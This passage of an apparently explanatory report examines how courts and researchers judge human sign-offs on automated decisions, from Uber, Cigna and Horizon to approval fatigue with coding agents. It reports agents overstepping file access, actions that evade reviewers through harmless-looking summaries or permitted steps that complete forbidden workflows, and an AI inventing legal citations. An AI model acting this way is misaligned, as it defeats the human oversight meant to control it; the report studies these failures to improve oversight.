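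Uber seems to have designed the temporary blocks to work without a reviewer. It argued that they were short and that drivers could dispute them. A chance to complain afterwards is a safeguard, but it doesn't involve a person in the original decision. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. In the payment case, a bank's complaints line would likewise not count as the clerk's approval.

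The fine covers both the lack of a human reviewer and Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. PPC Land notes that the published summary doesn't divide the amount between the two breaches, so it doesn't show how much of the fine was for the missing reviewer. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about 44.5 billion euros, and the legal maximum is 4 percent of turnover. Uber has appealed, so the amount and the findings could both change. The authority accepts that Uber has stopped the conduct.

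According to PPC Land, a European Commission proposal published in November 2025 would change Article 22 of the GDPR from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions. If it became law, companies might rely less on claiming that a human took part. Meanwhile, the Dutch authority has been moving towards a stricter view of what taking part means. Its 2025 draft guidance would require reviewers to have the authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case calls for it.

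### Cigna and the button

The American health insurer Cigna has decided some claims using a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which compares the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis. Patients sued in 2023 after the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were using PxDx to reject claims in bulk.

The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's PxDx system automatically denied claims that didn't match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. It alleges that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

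At an average of 1.2 seconds each, all the reviews together would have taken about 100 hours. But an average doesn't show how a doctor spent the time. A doctor who spent 20 minutes on a list of 1,000 denials and then clicked once would also have averaged 1.2 seconds. That doctor might have read ten files carefully and ignored the other 990, or checked only that the list used the right medical criteria. To tell which happened, a court would need to know which files the doctor opened.

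In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies the allegations about speed and batch sign-offs, and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, and says it used the process to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments.

Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case on 31 March 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let only some of the claims continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) sets out the result:

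| Claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna breached its fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of plan members | Continued for some of the patients |
| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Continued for some of the patients |
| Cigna wrongly denied the benefits themselves | Dismissed, because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment; they could amend |
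| Claims by three patients whose requests, according to Cigna, never went through PxDx | Dismissed, because those patients had no standing to sue over it |

The surviving claims depended on the wording of the health plans, which required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used PxDx. Drozd held that the plans couldn't reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", so the patients had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty.

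This is the clearest judicial statement in these cases that a click doesn't turn a machine's decision into a human one. But Drozd was interpreting a contract term, and he assumed the alleged facts were true, because at this stage a judge decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. He made no finding that any doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, and his reasoning doesn't depend on the figure. If the plan had required only that a doctor "authorise" each denial, Cigna would have had a better argument.

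Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first-named plaintiff, alleged that Cigna refused to pay 198 dollars for an ultrasound her doctor had ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and that Cigna's own coverage policy described such scans as medically necessary. The court dismissed her claims, among others, because PxDx had not, on Cigna's account, handled them. A claim can therefore fail because of the deployer's record of which process handled a decision, before anyone examines the quality of the human review.

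The case was still pending in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) lists two remaining named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, and a trial date of 30 November 2027. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The lawyers were sharing that evidence with a similar case in Connecticut. The court had not decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other patients, so the number of sign-offs in dispute was uncertain.

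### Subpostmasters who had to sign

The subpostmasters who ran many of Britain's post office branches signed regular accounts produced by Horizon, a computer system the Post Office began installing in 1999. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, dealt with any difference, and signed a statement that the accounts were accurate.

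If Horizon calculated that 3,000 pounds was missing, the subpostmaster could make up the shortfall with their own money or choose "settle centrally", which moved it to an account with the Post Office. The screen had no button for disputing the figure. A subpostmaster could phone a helpline, but still had to accept the figure on the system to move into the next trading period and keep the branch open. The Post Office then commonly treated the amount as a debt.

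In a group action by about 550 subpostmasters, the Post Office argued that these signatures were binding. It relied on an old principle of agency law, under which someone who handles another person's money and delivers an account of it is bound by that account unless they can prove a mistake. The subpostmasters would have had to prove that Horizon was wrong, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled most of the data that could prove it.

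In *Bates v Post Office (No 3)*, decided in March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser refused to treat a signed statement as a settled account when the subpostmaster had disputed a shortfall by phone. The subpostmaster still had to accept the shortfall on screen, so the signed statement was not evidence that they agreed with the figure. Fraser also held that the Post Office had to help identify the cause of an apparent shortfall and investigate it fairly before demanding the money. The Court of Appeal refused the Post Office permission to appeal.

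After the ruling, a subpostmaster's signature could still be evidence that they had counted the cash that evening, and could still matter if they had hidden a real loss. It couldn't establish that Horizon's figure was correct, because Horizon had produced that figure and the subpostmaster had no good way to check it. The clerk's "approved" has the same weakness if the only way to clear the payment queue is to approve everything in it.

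In a second judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in the Horizon software could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that an early version was "not remotely robust". A few days earlier, the Post Office had agreed to pay 57.75 million pounds to settle the group action, and most of the money went on legal and funding costs. Because of the settlement, no court in that action decided how much each of the 550 claimants had lost or which of their shortfalls came from bugs.

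The signatures had done much more harm in the criminal courts. Prosecutors used them to support charges of false accounting, the offence of dishonestly making or using a false account. Some subpostmasters had knowingly signed for missing cash because they could not explain the shortfall and would otherwise have had to close the branch. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed not to pursue a charge of theft.

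In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly and to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. In 2024 the UK and Scottish parliaments passed laws that quashed most of the remaining convictions. The legal system had taken roughly twenty years to stop treating a forced signature as strong evidence against the person who signed. The English presumption that computers work properly contributed to this delay, as did the Post Office's withholding of evidence of faults from the people it accused.

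### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By presenting the document, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. A judge can fine a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry, and a nominal review does not count as one.

The best-known AI case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer representing a passenger suing over a knee injury, asked ChatGPT for cases to support a filing, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases or checked that they existed.

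LoDuca's position was much like an approver's. Schwartz had used the AI system, and LoDuca trusted his work and signed the document, which let it go ahead. LoDuca told the court that he had relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. But Judge Kevin Castel held that LoDuca had violated Rule 11 and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay a $5,000 penalty.

Judge Castel sanctioned Schwartz and LoDuca for more than failing to check the cases. After the airline's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find the cases, the two men kept defending them, and LoDuca gave the court a false reason for requesting more time. Castel wrote that the outcome could have been quite different if they had admitted the problem early. Because he had started the sanctions proceedings himself, he also had to find bad faith, which is harder to prove than carelessness. The case is therefore not a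 simple precedent for punishing anyone who approves a machine's mistake.

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) shows the effect of a signature more clearly. Rudwin Ayala, a lawyer, used his firm's in-house AI tool to add cases to a court filing about a hoverboard that had allegedly caused a house fire. Eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. Two other lawyers, Michael Morgan and Taly Goody, had let their signatures go on the filing without reading it. All three quickly admitted the mistake and apologised, but Judge Kelly Rankin fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each, ruling that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to check. The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case.

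Neither judge had to work out how long a proper review would have taken, because looking up a case in a legal database is easy and the signers hadn't done it. The signers also had the training to understand what they were signing and the power to refuse. All three seem to have met the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility.

Rule 11 also requires a law firm to share responsibility when one of its lawyers breaks the rule, unless the circumstances are exceptional, so LoDuca's firm shared the penalty. The firm had itself contributed to the problem, because its research subscription gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases.

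A firm that took precautions may escape sanctions even when its lawyers do not. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented, but did not punish their firm, Butler Snow, because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. One of the three was a senior lawyer whose name was on the filings but who had not checked the citations. The filings concerned the exchange of evidence before trial, which Rule 11 doesn't cover, so the judge relied on the court's own disciplinary powers. After a bad payment, a deployer would likewise want its written policy to protect the company and the approver to take the blame. Vicarious liability would make that harder in an ordinary negligence claim.

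Nothing like Rule 11, which governs lawyers' signatures on court filings, applies to the clerk's ordinary click to approve an invoice. The company could create a duty by having its clerks certify that they had phoned the supplier about any change of bank details, but the certificate would be fair evidence against a clerk only if the company had given the clerk time to call and the supplier's phone number.

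### The safety operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone at the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

Vasquez's responsibility came from her role as the car's operator, since nobody asked her to approve anything. Her case is therefore closer to supervising an agent continuously than to approving one payment. It also produced much better evidence than most approvals do. The car recorded its sensor data, and a camera inside recorded her face. The streaming service Hulu also had records of a television show playing on her phone during the trip, and these were independent because neither Uber nor Vasquez controlled them.

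The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg, but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It kept changing the classification, and did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path |
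| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, then held back any braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road, but she spent about a third of the trip looking down. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. If an alert 0.2 seconds before the crash had been her only chance to act, nobody could fairly have blamed her for missing it. Vasquez has disputed that she was watching the show, and her lawyers said she was only listening to it while checking work messages on another phone.

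In November 2019 the board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by not properly assessing the risks of its tests, supervising its operators badly, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its camera footage to see whether they were using their phones. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

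In March 2019 a county attorney in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury charged its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Elish treats the operator, Vasquez, as an example of a moral crumple zone. This view is supported by the fact that investigators found serious failures at Uber, yet only Vasquez was convicted. But she had a brake, several seconds, and a clear instruction to watch the road, which made her more than a bystander. The better criticism is that the criminal case examined only her conduct, although Uber's decisions had made her inattention both more likely and more dangerous.

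Federal law would have barred parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about Uber in a lawsuit for damages, although they could have used much of the factual evidence its investigators collected. A court might also decline to adopt the division of blame in a company's internal review of an AI failure.

### Which facts counted

The people deciding these cases relied on different facts:

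| Case | Time spent | Material seen | Power to refuse | Duty attached to the signature or role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fraud reviews, 2023 | No finding | Uber did not show what reviewers had weighed | Uber did not show that reviewers had influenced the result | On Uber, under data protection law |
| Uber's automatic deactivations, 2026 | None, as there was no reviewer | None | None | On Uber, under data protection law |
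| Cigna, 2025 ruling | Alleged at 1.2 seconds, not decided | Alleged that doctors opened no files, not decided | No finding | Health plan required a medical director to decide |
| Horizon, 2019 | Unimportant | Subpostmasters lacked the data behind the figure | No way to dispute it on screen | Court refused to treat the signature as binding |
| Rule 11 | Unimportant | Signers had not read the cases | Complete | On the lawyer, and usually the firm as well |
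| Tempe | Operator looked down for about a third of the trip | Road was in view, but the alert came too late | Could brake or steer | On the operator, to watch the road |

The time an approver spent on a review attracts the most attention, but it decided none of the disputes over a sign-off. It is useful mainly as a reason to look for other evidence. Two seconds may be enough for a clerk to compare two account numbers shown side by side, while an hour would not have helped a subpostmaster who couldn't see where Horizon's figure came from.

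Who owed the duty made the biggest difference. A poor review hurt Uber because data protection law required Uber to have a human take part, and it could hurt Cigna because the plan promised a doctor's decision. It hurt LoDuca and Morgan because Rule 11 required them to check. Before the company in the payment case can blame its clerk for a careless click, it has to identify what the clerk had a duty to check.

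A duty alone did not make the blame fair. The Post Office also claimed that its subpostmasters had a duty to account for the money, and prosecutors convinced many criminal courts of this. Evidence that the subpostmasters couldn't refuse or investigate the figure, together with proof that the software was faulty, eventually discredited the signatures. A court reading an approval log should therefore ask what would have happened if the approver had clicked "reject".

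These cases are only a rough guide to AI agents. Horizon was accounting software, and neither PxDx nor Uber's fraud rules resembled an agent that plans its own steps and uses tools. The lawyers used generative AI, but it only wrote text, and a human filed it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal decision, concerned a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer, but nobody had approved the answer before the customer saw it. None of the decisions dealt with an agent that changed the details of an action after a person approved them, which is the possibility that would help the clerk most.

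These cases also don't show how a court would divide the loss between a firm and its approver. The drivers and the patients pursued companies, and the judges in the Rule 11 cases were punishing misconduct, not compensating a victim. The Tempe crash could have led to a ruling on this, because both the operator and the company had plainly made mistakes and the evidence about each was unusually good. But Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, and no civil court decided how much of the fault was Vasquez's.

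## Studies of whether approvers really review

Vasquez's case is unusual because a camera recorded where she was looking. Most approvals are recorded only as a click, so a court that wants to know how closely approvers usually look at what they approve has to turn to research. Most of the recent studies involve programmers and coding agents, so a court should use some caution in applying their results to a finance clerk.

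### From automation bias to approval fatigue

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that flagged problems. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time. Students who watched the gauges without a computer responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time.

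Those students were watching for a rare failure, whereas an agent's user has to answer a stream of questions, often while trying to get other work done. The result is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike automation bias, which comes from relying on the machine, approval fatigue comes from the number of requests, so it can affect even someone who distrusts the agent.

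Newer studies can also follow real approvals over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 reviewers who had each done at least ten reviews of code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

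Yu and colleagues think habit explains the increase in approval better than growing, well-founded trust does, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the agents received updates during the study. Nobody measured directly whether the code had improved.

### Approval rates reported by agent companies

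Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether an approver really reviews requests. OpenAI has a separate AI agent that reviews risky actions by its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and it rejected seven. If most requests are harmless, a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

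Anthropic's better evidence comes from a test in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

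The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than a clerk handling an employer's money. Anthropic published the result while making its automated check the default, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people did. Even so, a failure rate of 86 percent on clearly dangerous commands is hard to explain by the setting alone.

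### Approvals given by a setting

Sometimes nobody saw a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have bypassed permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A log that stores only answers to approval prompts would omit those interruptions, which may be the best evidence that the user was paying attention.

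*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some reports described agents wiping whole drives or leaking passwords, while others described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. The action was auto-approved in 80 of these and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports having both problems.

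A typical uninformative prompt asks for permission to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. A user could read the whole prompt and still not know what they were approving.

The reports can't show how often review fails, because people post when they lose files, not when nothing goes wrong. They do show that a log entry marked "approved" needs a second field stating whether a person answered a prompt about this action or an earlier setting allowed it. If a setting allowed it, the useful evidence is who chose that setting, when, and whether the employer permitted its use.

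### What approvers say about their own care

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them, and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys, so they may review less carefully than they reported.

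About three quarters of the respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so for requests they hadn't expected. An approver who skims most requests may therefore still have studied the one in dispute.

Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. The warning applies equally in court. If the clerk had approved five earlier changes of bank details without comment, the company could not safely conclude that the clerk was content to let such changes through unchecked.

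### Do rules written in advance work better?

People who tire of prompts could set rules beforehand instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these. The other 7, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went too far.

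One group approved every action. A second group decided on only the ten actions that an AI filter passed on to them, including all seven that went too far. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent for those who reviewed every action and 54 percent for those with the filter. Only the difference between the rule writers and those who reviewed every action remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules mostly failed because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

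The people who wrote rules may have approved so readily because they felt that choosing "ask" was precaution enough, but Yan didn't test this. The late recruits all joined this group, which weakens the random assignment, although the result was similar without them. No real money or messages were at risk.

Participants who approved each action still let through 40 percent of those that went too far, so a company's written policy that its agent must always ask before spending is weak evidence that anyone controlled the spending. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so an approver's sincere testimony that they felt in charge proves little about how well they checked.

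### Choices and the sense of responsibility

The design of a decision also affects whether approvers feel it is theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen listed six, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

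Participants with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. Having two options removed most of the difference. Participants with one option also decided faster and more accurately, but only because the AI always left a correct action available in the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash.

An approval prompt resembles the single-option screen because it offers one proposal and a way to refuse it. Participants could also refuse every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and refusing could not save the drone. Refusing is more useful to a clerk, because rejecting a payment keeps the money in the account.

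A clerk's weak sense of responsibility counts against the company's design, but it doesn't excuse the clerk, who may have had full power to stop the payment. An employer that wants its clerks to feel responsible for their decisions could let them choose between paying now, calling the supplier first and passing the invoice to a manager. The record would then show which of these options the clerk had.

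### Four hundred approvals in an hour

Suppose the clerk approved 400 payments between three and four o'clock, including the one for 48,000 euros. That leaves an average of nine seconds each. To decide whether the clerk really reviewed them, an investigator might check the record for viewing time, material opened, queue length, rejection rate and results on planted test cases.

For viewing time, the investigator needs to know how long a real review takes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, offer a rough yardstick. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 proposals each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In their main example, an agent may send an auditor summary totals only, but copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary,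 so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Action details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
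| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. At 33.2 seconds each, 400 payments would take about three hours and 40 minutes, so an hour looks far too short. But checking an invoice can be much quicker than tracing a file through several steps, especially for an expert who knows the suppliers.

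The clerk's average review time, like the 1.2 seconds alleged against Cigna's doctors, can also hide a sensible division of effort. If the clerk spent three seconds on each of 380 familiar payments, 41 minutes would remain for the other 20, or just over two minutes each. The record should therefore store the review time for each payment.

Long review times can also mislead, since a clerk may leave the window open while doing something else. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between submitting a change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The changes had probably spent longer waiting in a queue, so the increase does not show that reviewers were becoming more thorough.

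The record might also show that the clerk opened the invoice and the supplier's bank details. But a clerk can open a page without reading it, and doesn't need to open anything if the first screen already shows both account numbers. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved about a third of the unsafe proposals even with the full log in front of them. A better use of this part of the record, suggested by Mitchell and colleagues, is to check whether a reviewer looks for more information as the stakes rise. A clerk who opens the supplier's file for large or unusual payments, but not for the monthly phone bill, is probably exercising judgment.

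Queue length is stronger evidence about the employer than about the clerk. If 400 payments were waiting at three o'clock and the bank's deadline was four, somebody had given the clerk an average of nine seconds to review each one. Without a deadline, a long queue means little because the clerk could have left half of it until morning, and a short queue doesn't prove that the clerk reviewed the payments carefully.

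The rejection rate depends on how often the agent is wrong. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer has about a 67 percent chance (0.999 to the 400th power) of approving 400 proposals in a row. A person who never looked would approve all 400 every time, so an unbroken run of approvals hardly distinguishes the two. If one proposal in 50 is bad, a perfect reviewer has less than one chance in 3,000 of finding nothing to reject, and the same run would be strong evidence that the reviewer was not checking properly. To use this field, a court needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate.

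Planted test cases avoid that problem because the company knows the right answer. It could add ten fake invoices with altered bank details to the clerk's queue, after making sure that approving one can't move any money. With only ten fakes, a clerk who caught eight could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Crude fakes would also overstate how well the clerk would do against a competent fraudster. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, so a fake planted at five past three would be weak evidence of the clerk's attention at ten to four.

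Even a good test measures how vigilant the clerk usually is, not whether the clerk checked the disputed payment. An approver's own changes or additions would be stronger evidence about a particular approval. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a mode in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's details or add context before it runs. A clerk who corrected the amount on an invoice almost certainly looked at it, though an invoice may go uncorrected because it was right.

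### The privacy cost of checking reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues call collecting these fields a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If managers question every approval made in under ten seconds, clerks will learn to wait at least ten seconds before approving. If managers expect rejections, clerks may reject a few harmless invoices each day, delaying payments to suppliers.

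European data protection authorities give the systematic monitoring of employees as an example of processing that probably needs a formal impact assessment before it begins. A company that used AI to score its clerks' attention might also be running a high-risk system under the AI Act, whose list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour.

A company can collect less and still have useful evidence. A stored copy of the approval screen shows what information the company gave the clerk, without tracking the clerk's mouse or eyes. Results from planted tests can be reported for a whole team, which is enough to show that a process is failing. But team figures won't help a careful clerk who is wrongly accused, and who might want a detailed personal record. One compromise is to keep individual data for a limited time and open it only in a dispute.

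### Approving a batch

Companies can also reduce the number of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because it uses up the reviewer's attention. The argument is based on modelling rather than a study of tired reviewers, but the result of Anthropic's planted test is consistent with it.

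Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks it needed fewer interruptions, and the agents succeeded as often as before. Their tests didn't measure whether people notice more when they review everything at the end.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with larger decisions, though they probably rejected many of the plans because they wanted something different, not because the plans were dangerous. A single review at the end has drawbacks. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment whose 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Some actions also need their own prompt, such as those that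 could leak a password, because nobody can undo the leak.

Batching could let the clerk review the payments much better in the same hour. Suppose 385 of the 400 payments go to accounts the company has paid before, for ordinary amounts, and 15 involve new bank details. The clerk could spend three minutes on each of the 15 and the remaining quarter of an hour reviewing the rest as a list. The approval record would need to include every payee, account and amount in the batch, and the rule used to sort the payments.

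That rule then determines where the clerk looks, and an attacker would try to exploit it. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. If the software had put the fraudulent 48,000-euro payment among the 385, approval of the list would be weak evidence against the clerk. An investigator would have more reason to ask who wrote the sorting rule and how they tested it.

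## Mock-jury experiments on who gets the blame

Suppose the company sues its vendor over the 48,000 euros in an American court, and the vendor answers that the clerk approved 400 payments in an hour. A jury may have to decide whether the clerk was careless and how to split the fault. Decided cases give little idea of how jurors would do this, so researchers have asked volunteers to judge invented cases.

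Most of these experiments use vignettes, which are short written accounts of a case. Researchers randomly give each volunteer one of several versions that differ in one or two facts, then compare the answers. The results matter less in England, where judges decide nearly all civil claims. In the United States they can matter even without a trial, because the parties base settlements partly on what they expect a jury would do.

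### Radiologists who missed what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown, and his colleagues on how an AI's findings affect a doctor's liability. In the experiment, 1,334 adults judged a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other it was a chest abnormality in a patient who was treated too late and died. Some versions didn't mention AI, while in others an AI either missed the problem too or found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

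In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues used the brain case again with 282 participants. An AI correctly flagged an emergency patient's scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, while in the other the radiologist also read it beforehand without the AI. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

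| Version of the brain case | Experiment | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 2025 | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 2025 | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it does | 2025 | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 2025 | Nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 2026 | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 2026 | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

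Jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly for missing a finding when the AI had correctly identified it. If the radiologist had first done a reading without the AI, jurors judged them about as harshly as when nobody mentioned AI, although this compares two experiments with different participants. The 22-point gap within the 2026 experiment is stronger evidence, and chance alone would very rarely produce it.

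It is less clear why the extra reading helped. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the researchers didn't study the reasons. Reading the scan twice gave the radiologist a second look and a chance to form an opinion before the AI could influence it. Jurors may have given credit for either. If they mainly rewarded the second look, a company could get the same benefit by having its clerk check a flagged payment again. If they mainly rewarded the independent opinion, the clerk would need to compare the invoice with the supplier's file before seeing the agent's recommendation.

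These radiologists are more like a clerk who dismissed a correct fraud warning than one who accepted a bad proposal. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality. A clerk who accepts a fraudulent payment proposal would usually be in that position, because the agent that proposed it has normally missed the fraud too.

Judging doctors more harshly when they disagree with an AI could also make human review worse. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to contradict the AI because they will be penalized if they are wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A clerk with the same worry would reject every payment the agent flags, which does little harm when the agent is usually right but a lot when it flags half the suppliers.

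### Doctors who did what the AI advised

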